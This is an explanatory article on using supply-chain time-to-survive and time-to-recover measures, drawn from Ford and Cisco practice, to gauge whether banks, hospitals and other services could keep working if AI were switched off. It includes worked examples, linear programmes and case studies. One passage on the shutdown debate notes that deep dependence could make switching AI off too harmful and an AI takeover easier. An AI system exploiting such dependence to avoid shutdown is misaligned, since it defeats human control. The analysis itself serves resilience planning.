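# Time-to-Survive and Time-to-Recover as Measures of Society's Margin for Adapting to the Loss of AI

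## What the two times measure and why they are applied to AI

Companies use time-to-survive and time-to-recover to find weak points in their supply chains. Time-to-survive is how long a system can keep working after it loses one of its parts. Time-to-recover is how long it takes to get that part, or a substitute, working again. The system will stop unless it can survive for longer than the recovery takes. One can make the same comparison for a society that relies on artificial intelligence, by asking whether its banks, hospitals and power grids could keep working without AI until people had replaced it.

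In 2011, floods in Thailand disrupted one of Ford's second-tier suppliers (a company that sells to Ford's suppliers rather than to Ford), and Ford idled global production of one of its most profitable product lines. Toyota lost production of more than 240,000 vehicles because of the same floods, and Intel cut its quarterly revenue target by $1 billion. *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) reports that Ford had more than 50 plants, up to ten tiers of suppliers between it and its raw materials, and some 4,400 supplier sites in the first tier alone. Car makers know far less about the lower tiers. Ford's managers estimated that a conventional risk analysis of the first-tier sites would take two or three years, by which time it would be out of date.

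### The two times and the margin

Simchi-Levi and colleagues define time-to-recover as the time a supplier's site needs to return to full functionality, and time-to-survive as the longest the whole system can run "without performance loss" while that site is out. For a car maker, performance loss means customers who want a car can't have one. That standard is too strict for a hospital, which most people would not call a failure because its waiting times doubled for a week. So in the wider sense, time-to-survive is the longest time a system can keep delivering at or above a minimum service level after losing a component. The minimum service level is the lowest output or quality that still counts as the service surviving.

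Take a house that gets its water from a well. An electric pump fills a 600-litre tank, and the family uses 200 litres a day. One morning the pump burns out. The tank will last three days, and a new pump will take five days to arrive and go in. The margin is the difference between the two:

margin = time-to-survive − time-to-recover = 3 − 5 = −2 days

The family faces two days without water. If they can manage on 100 litres a day, the tank lasts six days and the margin is plus one day. Only the minimum service level has changed, not the pump or the tank, so a time-to-survive means very little unless that level is stated with it.

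Stopgaps count towards time-to-survive. If a neighbour runs a hose over the fence that gives 100 litres a day, the family's time-to-survive is unlimited, and the pump's delivery date matters much less. Only a working pump, or something that fully does its job, ends the time-to-recover. Likewise, a service whose staff can keep it at the minimum level by hand for as long as necessary has a positive margin, however long the AI is unavailable.

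### Where the measures came from

Time-to-recover is the older of the two measures. The networking company Cisco set up a supply-chain risk team in 2006. By 2010, managing risk at Cisco was "all about time to recovery", as one managing director put it in SupplyChainBrain's *Risk Management at Cisco Systems* (2010). Lance Solomon, who ran the risk team, explained in INFORMS's *Driving Value Chain Resiliency Through Analytics* (October 2010) that Cisco asked its suppliers, contract manufacturers and logistics firms how quickly each of their sites could recover from a disruption, "regardless of the cause".

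SCRLC's *How TTR drives SCRM*, an undated description of Cisco's method, defines time-to-recover as the number of weeks a site needs to restore 100% of its output, assuming the building is unusable and the workforce is still available. Cisco multiplied those weeks by the weekly revenue that depended on the site. If $2 million of weekly sales depended on a part with a ten-week recovery time, the exposure would be $20 million, even if the part cost a few cents. Cisco also let a site subtract its buffer stock from its recovery time, provided the stock was at least 50 miles away. The result is close to the margin with the sign reversed.

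The work that joined the two times came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In March 2012, David Simchi-Levi, an engineering professor there, proposed a model that removes each site from a supply chain in turn, for the length of its time-to-recover, and calculates the damage. He and his colleagues used it during a three-year project with Ford. The model needed a recovery time for every site, and suppliers were the obvious people to ask. In June 2015, Simchi-Levi wrote in The Conference Board's *Find the Weak Link in Your Supply Chain* that suppliers gave optimistic answers because they knew the manufacturer would not accept a long recovery time.

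Time-to-survive was the remedy. It depends on stocks, demand and alternative sources of supply, and the supplier's own estimate of its recovery does not enter the calculation. If a site's time-to-survive is very long, an error of 30% in its stated recovery time hardly matters. If it is a few days, somebody should go and question that supplier closely. (In the house with the well, this is the difference between a full swimming pool and a bucket when the plumber promises to be there on Tuesday.)

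By then, interest in the Ford method had spread beyond company supply chains. MIT News cited an article from the United Nations disaster-reduction office on flood risk as a sign of the method's wider influence.

### Impact before likelihood

Conventional risk assessment starts by estimating how probable each disaster is and how much harm it would do. Simchi-Levi and colleagues postpone estimating the probability. Rare and very damaging events are hard, often impossible, to assign a probability to, and managers who do receive such probabilities tend to distrust or disregard them. The supply chain also keeps changing, so the estimates become outdated. It is easier to work out what would happen if a given site shut down for two weeks. Whether a flood or a fire caused the shutdown, the damage often depends on how long it lasts, and the practical responses are often the same. Insurers reason in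 a similar way when they work out the maximum foreseeable loss, which is the loss if every safeguard fails. Structural engineers also do this when they remove one critical member from a design and check whether the rest would stand.

Companies consider how likely a disruption is once they know which losses would hurt. Cisco later combined its recovery times with the types and probabilities of events at each location, and Ford uses its model alongside older measures of supplier risk.

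The order of work suits AI rather well because there are no past cases of a whole sector losing AI from which to calculate a frequency. People who disagree sharply about the probability of such a loss could still agree about what a hospital would do on its first day without AI.

The cause of a disruption still matters to some extent. Even for car parts, Simchi-Levi and colleagues allow that recovery time may differ between, for example, a process failure and damaged tooling. The cause probably matters more with AI, because it determines what can serve as a replacement. Another copy of the same model will do after a fire in a data centre, but not if people switched the model off because they no longer trust it. In that case, other models from the same developer may also be under suspicion.

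### Depending on AI, and losing it

For both measures, a sector depends on AI if its service would eventually fall below the minimum level after it lost the AI, unless someone replaced the AI first. A sector can use a great deal of AI without depending on it in this sense.

British finance shows that firms can use AI widely without depending on it heavily. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) reports that about three quarters of firms already used AI when the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published their survey in November 2024. In the same survey, firms rated only about 16% of the AI uses that outside companies had implemented for them as highly material, according to the Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). These figures are two years old, so they may be out of date,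 and they rest on the firms' own judgement.

Shelby illustrates the distinction with two invented cases. One firm answers customers' questions with an AI assistant but keeps a staffed contact centre that could take over the whole load. The other monitors its payments with a machine-learning model and has scrapped the fixed rules it used before. Both firms use AI in an important service, but only the first has a fallback, a way for the service to continue without its AI component.

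Outside finance, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) describe AI in *Load-Bearing* as becoming essential to managing the American energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. They also expect AI to displace human labour gradually, which would leave people fewer chances to step in or reverse course.

"Losing AI" can mean very different things, and neither time has a value until someone specifies which loss they have in mind. Three loss scenarios cover most of the range:

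- Loss of one AI provider. A single company's models become unavailable, perhaps through an outage, a bankruptcy or a court order. Competitors' models still work, so recovery is mostly a matter of switching.
- Loss of all externally supplied AI models. Every model that an organisation reaches through an outside company's service goes at once. Whatever it runs on its own machines carries on, including any open-weight model (one whose parameters are public, so that others can download and run it) that it had installed beforehand.
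- Loss of all AI, including what is built into other products. This takes away the fraud score inside a bought-in payments package and the demand forecast inside a utility's planning software. Recovery then means older software, fixed rules or people, until AI returns.

Each scenario contains the one before it, so with each step time-to-survive can only stay the same or shrink, and time-to-recover will generally stay the same or grow. One bank could therefore have a comfortable margin in the first scenario and a negative one in the third. There is also less evidence for the broader scenarios. Single providers have outages, and the Financial Stability Board cites a working paper that found links between ChatGPT outages and the volume and volatility of trading in financial markets. There are no such natural experiments for the loss of all AI. Many organisations could not list what they would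 lose, since AI often arrives inside a vendor's product or through one team's workflow and, as Shelby notes, is never entered in the register of what each service relies on.

Time-to-survive can also be harder to estimate for AI than it was at Ford. A car maker can count the parts in its warehouses, which made time-to-survive the more trustworthy of the two numbers. In a service that depends on AI, the closest equivalent to stock is often a group of people who still know how to do the work, and their skill can decline without anyone noticing. Shelby calls a fallback "fictional" when a firm has let the manual process behind it deteriorate. Optimism mainly affected the recovery times at Ford, but with AI it could inflate the survival times as well.

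### The disagreement behind the measure

The margin matters largely because people disagree about what would happen if they needed to switch AI off. Some hold that societies that lose a technology adapt in time by rationing, improvising and returning to older methods, so a shutdown would be painful but survivable. Others hold that deep dependence leaves no time for this, which would make a shutdown too harmful to carry out and an AI takeover easier. Both views depend on how long services last and how long replacements take. *The enrichment paradox* (2026), a mathematical model of skills that people delegate to AI, shows how the pessimistic case could come about. As the leftover capacity for relearning a skill falls from 0.25 to 0.01 on the model's scale, recovery time rises from 28 to 77.8 of the model's own time units, which should not be read as months. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*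 (2026) argues that the consequences of infrastructure failure depend on which functions fail, for how long and with what alternatives, and cautions that even widespread failure would not by itself establish an existential outcome.

### What exists so far

Applying the two times to society's dependence on AI is a proposal that combines methods developed for other purposes. No one appears to have published a series of time-to-survive or time-to-recover estimates for the loss of AI in any country or sector, though several pieces of work come close in different ways.

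*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes country-level indicators of vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity, and tries them out on Australia. Its worked examples concern cyber, chemical or biological attacks that AI might assist. A country could score well on those and still be unable to cope without AI. The framework also measures capacity at a single point in time, though the paper suggests that later versions could track changes.

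The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, comes closer to measuring dependence. It lists indicators that regulators could collect, such as the number of critical AI services that depend on a single provider. Its survey drew 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Fewer than half of respondents collected monitoring data every year, and none did so more often. The Board saw little evidence that authorities were examining in depth how easily firms could replace one AI service with another.

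The closest existing method is Shelby's, from July 2026. It extends the impact tolerance, a tool that British financial regulators already use. An impact tolerance is the most disruption to an important service that a regulated firm has declared it can allow. In Shelby's method, a firm lists the AI behind each such service and sorts it by what could take its place. AI is "substitutable" if the firm could adopt another model or provider within acceptable effort and time, "degradable" if the service could fall back on staff or fixed rules within its impact tolerance, and "irreducible" if there is no viable fallback. These categories describe the margin but don't measure it in days or weeks. Shelby leaves to future work a numerical score for the effort and time that substitution would take.

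## How the two times are calculated in a supply chain

A bicycle factory sells 100 bicycles a day. It buys saddles from two suppliers, A and B, at 50 a day each, and keeps 300 saddles in stock. One night A's workshop burns down. B can't work any faster, so after t days the factory will have had 300 + 50t saddles to use and will have needed 100t. It can fill every order for as long as

300 + 50t ≥ 100t

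The two sides are equal at t = 6, so the time-to-survive is 6 days. Suppose A needs 14 days to start delivering again. Over those 14 days the factory needs 1,400 saddles and has 300 + 700 = 1,000, so it fails to deliver 400 bicycles. The margin is 6 − 14 = −8 days, and the factory falls short by 50 bicycles on each of those 8 days, which again gives 400.

Ford can't calculate this by hand. It uses 130,000 different parts, many parts go into several vehicles, and a shortage of one part leaves the stock of all the others idle. Simchi-Levi and colleagues therefore use linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value of something when all the limits on it are straight-line relationships like the one above.

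### The network and the missing node

The method represents the supply chain as a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) joined by arrows that show where material goes next. Each node is one part, or one manufacturing step, at one particular site. A's saddles and B's saddles are therefore separate nodes, even if nobody could tell them apart. Each node has a stock, including goods in transit, and an estimated time-to-recover.

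The analyst removes one node for the length of its time-to-recover and leaves everything else running. A computer then searches for the company's best response, which might be to move stock between plants, order more from other suppliers, or idle some assembly lines so that scarce parts go into the most profitable vehicles. The output, sales or profit that the company still loses is the node's performance impact. The analyst then puts the node back and removes the next one.

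An analyst can also remove several nodes together, such as every part from one factory, or the same part from every supplier.

### The smallest loss for a given outage

The simplest version of the programme covers only the final plants and their products:

minimise Σⱼ fⱼlⱼ

subject to

Σᵢ yᵢⱼ + lⱼ ≥ dⱼt − sⱼ for every product j

Σⱼ yᵢⱼ ≤ cᵢt for every plant i that still works

with no yᵢⱼ or lⱼ below zero. The symbols mean:

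- t: the length of the outage, which is the time-to-recover of the missing node
- dⱼ: the demand for product j per day
- sⱼ: the finished stock of product j
- cᵢ: the number of units plant i can make per day
- fⱼ: the cost of losing one sale of product j, such as its profit margin
- yᵢⱼ: the amount of product j that plant i makes during the outage
- lⱼ: the sales of product j that the company loses

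The programme solves for the y's and l's, and the rest is data. Demand for product j over the whole outage is dⱼt. Stock and production meet some of it, and the remainder is counted as lost sales. The sums include only the plant-product links that survive the disruption. If fⱼ is 1 for every product, the programme counts lost vehicles instead of lost profit. An analyst can also make the cost per lost sale rise once losses pass some threshold, to allow for customers who switch permanently to a competitor.

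An analyst can model the loss of a supplier further back in the chain by assuming that production stops for every final product that needs its part. This is too pessimistic if the company could send the remaining parts to wherever they are most useful, so a larger programme tracks the parts through every tier. The table compares it with the programme for time-to-survive, which has almost the same conditions.

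| | Smallest loss for a given outage | Longest outage without loss |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | minimise Σⱼ fⱼlⱼ | maximise t |
| Parts | uⱼ ≤ Σᵢ yᵢⱼ / rₖⱼ | the same |
| Flow | Σⱼ yᵢⱼ ≤ uᵢ + sᵢ | the same |
| Missing node | uⱼ = 0 | the same |
| Demand | lⱼ + Σₘ uₘ ≥ dⱼt | Σₘ uₘ ≥ dⱼt |
| Capacity | Σₘ uₘ ≤ cₚt | the same |

Here uⱼ is the total that node j produces during the outage, and yᵢⱼ is the amount of material that node i sends to node j. None of the unknown quantities can be negative.

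The parts condition applies to every type of part k that node j needs. Each unit of node j's product contains rₖⱼ parts of type k, so rₖⱼ is 2 for the wheels on a bicycle. With forty wheels, the node can make only twenty bicycles, even if it has a thousand saddles. The sum runs over every node that supplies that type of part, so saddles from A and B are added together.

The flow condition stops a node from sending out more than it makes plus its stock, sᵢ. The demand condition sums over all the assembly lines that build product j. The capacity condition sums over everything that site p makes, and cₚ is the site's daily capacity.

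For the bicycle factory, A produces nothing, but its 300 saddles are still available, and B adds 50t. The programme gives a loss of 100t − (300 + 50t) = 50t − 300 bicycles for any outage longer than 6 days, which is 400 bicycles at 14 days.

### The longest outage without loss

A linear programme can find the time-to-survive by treating the outage length, t, as a variable. This is quicker than repeating the loss calculation for longer and longer outages until the loss first rises above zero. The programme leaves out lost sales, so production has to meet demand in full, and it finds the largest t for which this is possible. It remains linear because t is multiplied only by fixed numbers.

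If B could supply 100 saddles a day, the inequality would hold for every t and the time-to-survive would be unlimited. dⱼ reflects the minimum service level. If the factory needed to sell only 80 bicycles a day, it could last 10 days instead of 6, because 300 + 50t ≥ 80t holds until t = 10.

### What Ford found

Simchi-Levi and colleagues published masked versions of Ford's data, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single figure. An outage at 2,773 of the 4,534 sites they examined (61%) would not have reduced Ford's vehicle production, because stock and other sources would have lasted until the site recovered. At another 408 sites (9%), an outage would have had a very high impact, and the impact at the remaining 1,353 fell in between.

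The paper also reports that 2,600 first-tier sites had some effect on vehicle output, but those counts imply 1,761. The figures may come from different runs of the model, since the results change whenever stocks do.

The amount Ford spent at a site did not correlate with the profit it would lose without that site. Some of the largest exposures came from cheap, standard parts, such as a sensor that the purchasing department had given little attention because it spent so little on it. Ford had also been monitoring more than 400 sites whose loss would hardly have mattered, while about 1,500 others needed more attention. A two-week outage at one of the newly identified high-impact sites would have cost between several hundred thousand dollars and $2.5 billion in revenue.

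Cheap parts can be harder to protect than expensive ones. Ford spends a lot on seats and instrument panels, so it may be able to make their suppliers keep a backup factory in another region. It doesn't have that influence over a company that it buys very little from. Ford may also have no second supplier to turn to, because a few manufacturers often dominate the market for cheap, high-volume parts. Simchi-Levi and colleagues suggest designing vehicles around standard components, so that Ford buys more from each supplier and can ask for a backup factory.

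To compare sites, the researchers use a risk exposure index, which divides each site's performance impact by the largest impact in the analysis:

risk exposure index = performance impact of the site / largest performance impact of any site

The worst site always scores 1 and a harmless one scores 0. If losing supplier A means 400 fewer bicycles and the worst loss in the network is 10,000, A scores 0.04. If the factory then halves the worst loss to 5,000, A's score doubles to 0.08 although nothing about A has changed. The index is useful for ranking sites at one moment, but a site's score can rise when its risk has not.

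Many of Ford's suppliers had a time-to-survive of less than a week. SCDigest, a supply-chain news service, judged from the published chart that there were hundreds of them. Some other sites had a time-to-survive of more than 50 weeks. According to Simchi-Levi's article for The Conference Board, Ford could save money by halving the stock that covers such a site, with very little effect on its ability to cope with a disruption.

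Ford regularly updates the system with new stock figures. When a part's performance impact rises above a set level, Ford's purchasing staff receive an alert and look for the reason. During political problems in one region, they also used the system to identify the suppliers there with the highest exposure, and looked for alternatives.

### Where a better recovery estimate is needed

The model's recovery times come from past experience and from asking Ford's buyers or its suppliers, who tend to be optimistic. How much their optimism matters depends on the time-to-survive.

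Suppose supplier A promises to recover in 7 days but takes 14. With 300 saddles in stock, the factory expects to lose 50 bicycles but loses 400. Underestimating the recovery time by a factor of two leads it to underestimate the loss by a factor of eight. With 3,000 saddles in stock, the factory could survive for 60 days and would lose no bicycles despite the same error.

Simchi-Levi and colleagues suggest comparing each site's time-to-survive with its stated time-to-recover plus a safety allowance, and looking more closely at any site whose time-to-survive is shorter. The allowance is sufficient only if it is at least as large as the error in the supplier's estimate, and nobody knows that error in advance.

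A long recovery time alone is not a reason to worry. *Disruption risk mitigation in supply chains* (Gao, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2019) simulated a network of nine suppliers and shortened each one's recovery time in turn. Doing this for three of the four slowest suppliers barely changed average lost sales. The paper instead singled out a supplier with a middling recovery time, which made three different parts and held much of the network's spare stock.

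A supplier can also be too optimistic without any wish to please the manufacturer, because a site can reopen long before its customers are back to normal. Purdue University's *Predicting the Path to Supply-Chain Recovery* (2026) describes work with the car-parts maker Denso that found a 10-day stoppage at a semiconductor wafer plant could lead to six to twelve months of recovery. A supplier who gave "ten days" as its answer would have been right about the factory but would have badly misled the customer.

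### Choosing a plan when the duration is unknown

The loss depends on how long the outage lasts, but a company often has to decide how to use its stock before anyone knows that. For example, a car factory might have 300 chips in stock and no other supplier. It uses the chips in a small car that earns $1,000 and a large car that earns $3,000, and it normally sells 10 of each per day. The table shows the profit it would lose under two plans.

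| Plan | Outage of 15 days | Outage of 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Build both cars until the chips run out | nothing | $600,000 |
| Keep all the chips for the large car | $150,000 | $300,000 |

Neither plan is better in both columns. In other cases, one plan does at least as well as every alternative no matter how long the outage lasts, so the company can adopt it.

Where no such plan exists, Simchi-Levi and colleagues rank the possible durations by importance. The computer finds the smallest possible loss for the most important duration. Among the plans that achieve it, it picks those with the smallest loss for the next duration, and so on. The result is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other plan reduces the loss for one duration without increasing it for another.

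The order of the list can matter a great deal. The car factory keeps the chips for the large car if it puts 30 days at the top, but builds both cars if it puts 15 days there. The published procedure starts with the longest duration, which is the cautious choice, but managers can set their own ranking. A manager who ranks 15 days first because a long outage seems unlikely reintroduces some of the guesswork about probability that the method was meant to postpone.

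### How far the assumptions hold

The programme calculates the best possible response using complete information about every stock and order, whereas real managers spend the first days finding out what has happened. If the data are right, the calculated loss is therefore the least the company could suffer, and the calculated time-to-survive is the longest it could last.

Simchi-Levi and colleagues also assume that processing lead times and the costs of rerouting materials and converting production lines are negligible. They consider this reasonable because these are small compared with the effects of a severe disruption. That reasoning is fair for a ten-week outage but weaker when the time-to-survive is a few days.

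Suppose the bicycle factory finds a third supplier, C, that can deliver 25 saddles a day. If C starts at once, the time-to-survive rises from 6 days to 12. If C's first saddles arrive only after 5 days, the factory runs out after 7:

300 + 50t + 25(t − 5) ≥ 100t, so t ≤ 7

If C needs a week, it doesn't extend the time-to-survive at all. Many of Ford's suppliers had a time-to-survive of less than a week, so small delays could matter most at the sites the method identifies as urgent.

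Simchi-Levi told Supply Chain Dive that time-to-survive is "relatively objective" and simple to determine. That is true of stock if the records are accurate and the stock survives. The programme stops production at the missing node but leaves its stock available. If 100 of the 300 saddles had been in A's workshop when it burned, this would be wrong, and the time-to-survive would be 4 days. Cisco dealt with this problem by requiring buffer stock to be at least 50 miles away.

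Other suppliers' capacity is harder to check than stock. If B promises 90 saddles a day after the fire, the factory falls short by only 10 a day and can last 30 days. If B manages only 80, the time-to-survive halves to 15 days, although B's promise was wrong by only about a tenth. B has much the same reason as A to be optimistic, and may also have other customers who have just lost A. The researchers recognise that backup suppliers can become congested when several firms turn to them at once, and say the model could be extended to include this.

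Ford's analysis also removed only one node at a time. Gao and colleagues tested how much that matters, using a network of nine suppliers and four markets based on a case study of an internet provider. They compared two ways of spending the same budget on spare stock. One protected the network against the loss of any single supplier, as in the Ford method. The other also used estimates of how likely each supplier was to fail and which suppliers tended to fail together.

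In simulations, lost sales averaged 0.96 on the study's own scale with the single-supplier method and between 0.54 and 0.56 with the other method. In the worst tenth of cases, they averaged 5.15 with the single-supplier method and about 3.5 with the other.

The test suited the newer method. Two pairs of suppliers nearly always failed together, and Gao and colleagues made failures much more common than they would be in reality. Their method also needs estimates of probability from the start. Even so, the result is a good reason not to assume that a network is safe because it could survive the loss of any one node. (Failures that spread from one service to another raise a related difficulty, which a later section takes up.)

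### Later versions

The original programmes deal with a shortage of supply. *Identifying Risk Exposure in a Global Retail Supply Chain* (Xu, 2021) also considers what happens when customers stop buying. Goods keep arriving and the warehouses fill up, so time-to-survive becomes the time until the company runs out of storage space. If the bicycle factory has room for 1,000 more bicycles, and sales fall from 100 a day to 60 while production continues as before, its time-to-survive is 1,000 / (100 − 60) = 25 days.

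Xu also tried basing time-to-recover on the average lead time from the disrupted site to a distribution centre, weighted by route. A retailer can probably get lead times from its own shipping records, which would avoid suppliers' optimism. But a lead time doesn't measure how long it takes to rebuild a factory. The thesis ranks sites by risk exposure time, which is meant to show a company where to direct its attention and money first.

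Other versions use the same two times for different decisions. In a project for the mattress maker Tempur Sealy, described by MIT Supply Chain Management, researchers combined time-to-survive with a model of purchasing to put a value on precautions that work. This is difficult because a disruption that never happens leaves no damage to measure. By 2021 Simchi-Levi was presenting the method as a "stress test", a term from banking. SupplyChainBrain's *A Stress Test for Supply Chains, Part 2* (2021) describes a simulation on a digital twin, a software copy of the physical supply chain.

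### Comparisons with real disruptions

No independent study appears to have compared the method's predictions with the outcomes of a series of real disruptions. The closest thing to such a test is a forecast from February 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when Simchi-Levi and a colleague used the two times to estimate when typical companies would run out of parts from China. They predicted that the effect would peak in mid-March and force thousands of companies to slow or temporarily shut plants in the United States and Europe. Purdue University, where Simchi-Levi has worked since January 2026, counts the forecast as a success because the press reported widespread slowdowns and shutdowns in the week of 16 March.

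The timing is impressive, but those shutdowns had more than one possible cause. Baudin (2020) pointed out in April that the situation had reversed, with Chinese suppliers recovering while their customers shut down. A car plant could have closed in the predicted week while it still had plenty of Chinese parts. Crediting the forecast would require knowing which plants closed because they had run out of parts.

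A fire at one of Ford's suppliers shows how recovery estimates can change. On 16 September 2025, fire shut the Novelis aluminium plant in Oswego, New York, which supplies 40% of the American car industry's aluminium sheet, according to S&P Global. Eckert reported for Reuters that October that Novelis expected much of the plant to be out of action until the first quarter of 2026. Later that month, Ford's chief operating officer expected full production by the end of November or early December (Claims Journal, 2025).

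By 11 November, Novelis was aiming to restart its hot mill by the end of December. After a second fire on 20 November, it moved the restart to late in the second quarter of 2026 (Novelis, 2025). *Novelis redémarre la production de son usine d'aluminium de New York* (Lemonde, 2026) reported in June that production had resumed after nine months.

Ford's estimate in October implied that the plant would recover in about eleven weeks, but it took about 38 weeks to restart. The second fire probably accounts for most of the difference, although the expected restart date had already slipped by a few weeks before that fire. A single fixed recovery time for each site makes no allowance for a second fire.

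The case also gives a rough idea of Ford's time-to-survive. Transport Topics' *Ford Sees Up to $2 Billion Profit Hit From Aluminum Plant Fire* reported that by 23 October Ford had already cut production of some affected vehicles. If a cut in production counts as a loss, Ford's time-to-survive was five weeks at most.

Ford expected to build 100,000 fewer vehicles in 2025 because of the first fire, and to make up most of them in 2026. The linear programme cannot represent this catch-up, because it counts every sale missed during the outage as permanently lost. A proper test would compare the outcome with the two times Ford's model gave for the Oswego plant before the fire, but Ford does not appear to have published them.

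## Defining survival for a service that depends on AI

A car maker that loses a supplier can keep building cars from the parts in its warehouse. A hospital that loses its AI for reading scans has no stock of readings, because nobody can read a scan before it is taken. Unless a second model takes over at once, the hospital's performance drops with the next patient.

The standard that Simchi-Levi and colleagues used for Ford allows no performance loss. By that standard, almost every use of AI would have a time-to-survive close to zero, and a streaming service's film recommendations would score the same as software that helps dispatch ambulances. Setting a minimum service level helps to tell them apart, but the definition must also allow for work that can wait.

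Some AI output stays usable for a while. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Service Inventory to Improve Performance* treats stored work as a kind of inventory for service companies. A bank could score all its existing customers for loans every night and keep using the last set of scores for a few weeks after it lost the model, but it would have no scores for people who weren't yet customers.

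### Postponing work instead of storing it

Anderson and Morrice (2002), in *Capacity and Backlog Management in Queuing-Based Supply Chains*, simulated services in which work starts only after an order arrives, as is common in insurance, finance and health care. These services hold no finished stock, so managers can control the backlog only by changing capacity.

When such a service loses its AI, the backlog grows each day by the difference between demand and what the remaining staff and software can handle. The service survives until the backlog reaches the most it can tolerate:

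time-to-survive = tolerable backlog ÷ (demand − capacity without AI)

The calculation for the bicycle factory had the same form: 300 saddles ÷ (100 − 50) = 6 days. The factory used up saddles that its suppliers had made earlier, whereas a service puts off work. If capacity without AI is at least as large as demand, the backlog doesn't grow and the time-to-survive is unlimited.

An office can calculate its tolerable backlog from the longest acceptable wait. If staff take cases in the order they arrive, every case that came in after the oldest waiting case is still waiting. An office that receives 1,000 cases a day and lets nobody wait more than six days can therefore tolerate a backlog of 6,000.

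Any queue before the loss uses up part of this allowance. Anderson and Morrice note that service companies often keep a queue on purpose, because it keeps their staff busy and can be a sign of future profits. In their simulation, the queue also varied more when managers were slow to adjust staffing. With 20 jobs arriving per day, its standard deviation rose from about 6 jobs to about 8 as the adjustment time went from 10 days to 30. So an office could easily lose its AI when its queue is already long.

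The formula is little help for services whose work can't be delayed. A card payment can't wait six days, and a power grid has to balance supply and demand every second. For these services, the time-to-survive is close to zero unless the fallback meets the minimum service level immediately.

### An office that loses its AI

Imagine a benefits office that receives 1,000 cases a day. AI does most of the work, and the staff could handle 400 cases a day without it. The office can tolerate a backlog of 6,000 and starts with none. When the AI stops, 600 cases a day go unanswered:

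time-to-survive = 6,000 ÷ (1,000 − 400) = 10 days

Suppose the office has lost only one AI provider. It takes 15 days to install another company's model:

margin = 10 − 15 = −5 days

By day 15, the backlog is 9,000, which is half as much again as the office can tolerate.

If the office has lost every AI model, it has to replace the AI with people. Training takes 20 days, and capacity stays at 400 until then. After that, new staff raise the daily capacity by 25 cases each day. The office needs another 600, which takes 600 ÷ 25 = 24 days, so full capacity returns on day 44:

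margin = 10 − 44 = −34 days

The backlog by then is about 19,000 cases. DRJ's business-continuity glossary describes backlogs too large to clear, and this is one because the staff handle 1,000 cases a day while 1,000 new ones arrive. The queue stays the same length, and everybody waits 19 days. If the office trained enough people to handle 1,100 cases a day, it would still need about 190 days to clear the queue. Claimants may therefore not notice that the time-to-recover ends on day 44.

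To survive until the other company's model was ready, the office would need staff who could handle 600 cases a day without AI, since 6,000 ÷ 400 = 15. To survive the loss of every model, it would need staff who could handle about 760 a day from the start.

The figure of 760 includes the work that new staff do before the replacement is complete. The simple formula leaves out this work because it treats capacity as fixed, so it occasionally gives the wrong answer. If the office could tolerate a backlog of 20,000, the formula would give a time-to-survive of 33 days and a margin of −11 days, but the backlog would level off at about 19,000 and the office would survive. When capacity returns gradually, it is safer to add up the backlog day by day.

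These numbers are made up, but the slow return of human capacity is realistic. Anderson and Morrice consider it common for a service to take longer to adjust its capacity than it aims to take to complete an order, especially when that capacity is people. In their standard case, the service aims to complete an order in 10 days and takes 20 days to adjust its capacity. Such a service would tend to have a negative margin if it could replace AI only by hiring new staff.

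### The nearest existing measures

Companies already use two terms in planning for interruptions that resemble time-to-survive and time-to-recover. The University of Oxford's *Business Continuity* glossary, which draws on international standards, defines the maximum tolerable period of disruption as the time until the harm from not providing a service becomes unacceptable. The recovery time objective is the target time, within that period, for resuming the work at a minimum acceptable capacity.

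The maximum tolerable period starts when the service stops, whereas time-to-survive starts when the service loses its AI. If the benefits office closed completely, it would have 6,000 cases waiting after 6 days. Because its staff can still process 400 cases a day without AI, the backlog would take 10 days to reach 6,000, so the office's time-to-survive is 10 days.

The recovery time objective is a target, while time-to-recover is an estimate of how long recovery will take. By definition, the target falls within the maximum tolerable period, so subtracting the target from that period would never give a negative margin for an organisation that followed the definition, however badly it had prepared. The benefits office could set a recovery time objective of five days even if the new model would take 15.

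British financial regulation adds the impact tolerance. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, requires firms to express this tolerance as a length of time, together with any other relevant measure. The Authority suggests that a firm imagine a service being unavailable for some period, judge the harm, and then consider longer periods until the disruption would endanger the firm, its policyholders or the financial system. Firms should ignore the cause and probability of the disruption at this stage, much as Ford does.

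A firm can set a tolerance that combines time and volume, such as a maximum period for which a service may run below a certain percentage of its normal capacity. Without AI, the benefits office runs at 40%. If its tolerance is two days below 50%, it fails after two days. With the threshold lowered to 40%, it never fails, even though its backlog keeps growing. Where work piles up, the tolerance also needs a limit on the backlog or the wait.

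An impact tolerance is a good basis for setting the minimum service level, but it doesn't predict how long the firm would maintain that level. Firms have to find this out by testing "severe but plausible" scenarios. The Prudential Regulation Authority accepts that some firms would exceed their tolerances if power or telecommunications failed, and a firm might argue that the loss of all AI should be treated the same way. But the regulator also expects firms to test scenarios in which they would exceed their tolerances, so this argument shouldn't excuse a bank from examining the loss of all AI. The bank's board could still decide that exceeding the tolerance in that scenario was acceptable, as long as it could explain why.

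Australia's rules come closer to what is needed to measure the margin. APRA's *Prudential Practice Guide CPG 230 Operational Risk Management* (2026), from the country's regulator of banks, insurers and pension funds, covers a requirement that firms set both a maximum period of disruption and the minimum service level they would maintain under alternative arrangements. For the benefits office, the alternative arrangement is processing 400 cases a day by hand.

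### Whether a fallback would work

Shelby combines the three categories of AI introduced earlier (substitutable, degradable and irreducible) with a rating of criticality, which is how much an AI component contributes to an important service and how badly its failure would disrupt that service. Together they place the component in one of four tiers:

| Tier | Criticality | Substitutability | What the firm should do |
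|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Irreducible: no viable fallback | Seek assurance from the provider, plan an exit, inform the board and try to make the AI replaceable |
| 2 | High | Degradable to staff or fixed rules, or substitutable by another model | Set a tolerance for running without the AI, and rehearse doing so |
| 3 | Low | Irreducible | Make sure the AI doesn't spread into critical services unnoticed |
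| 4 | Low | Substitutable | Apply ordinary monitoring and change control |

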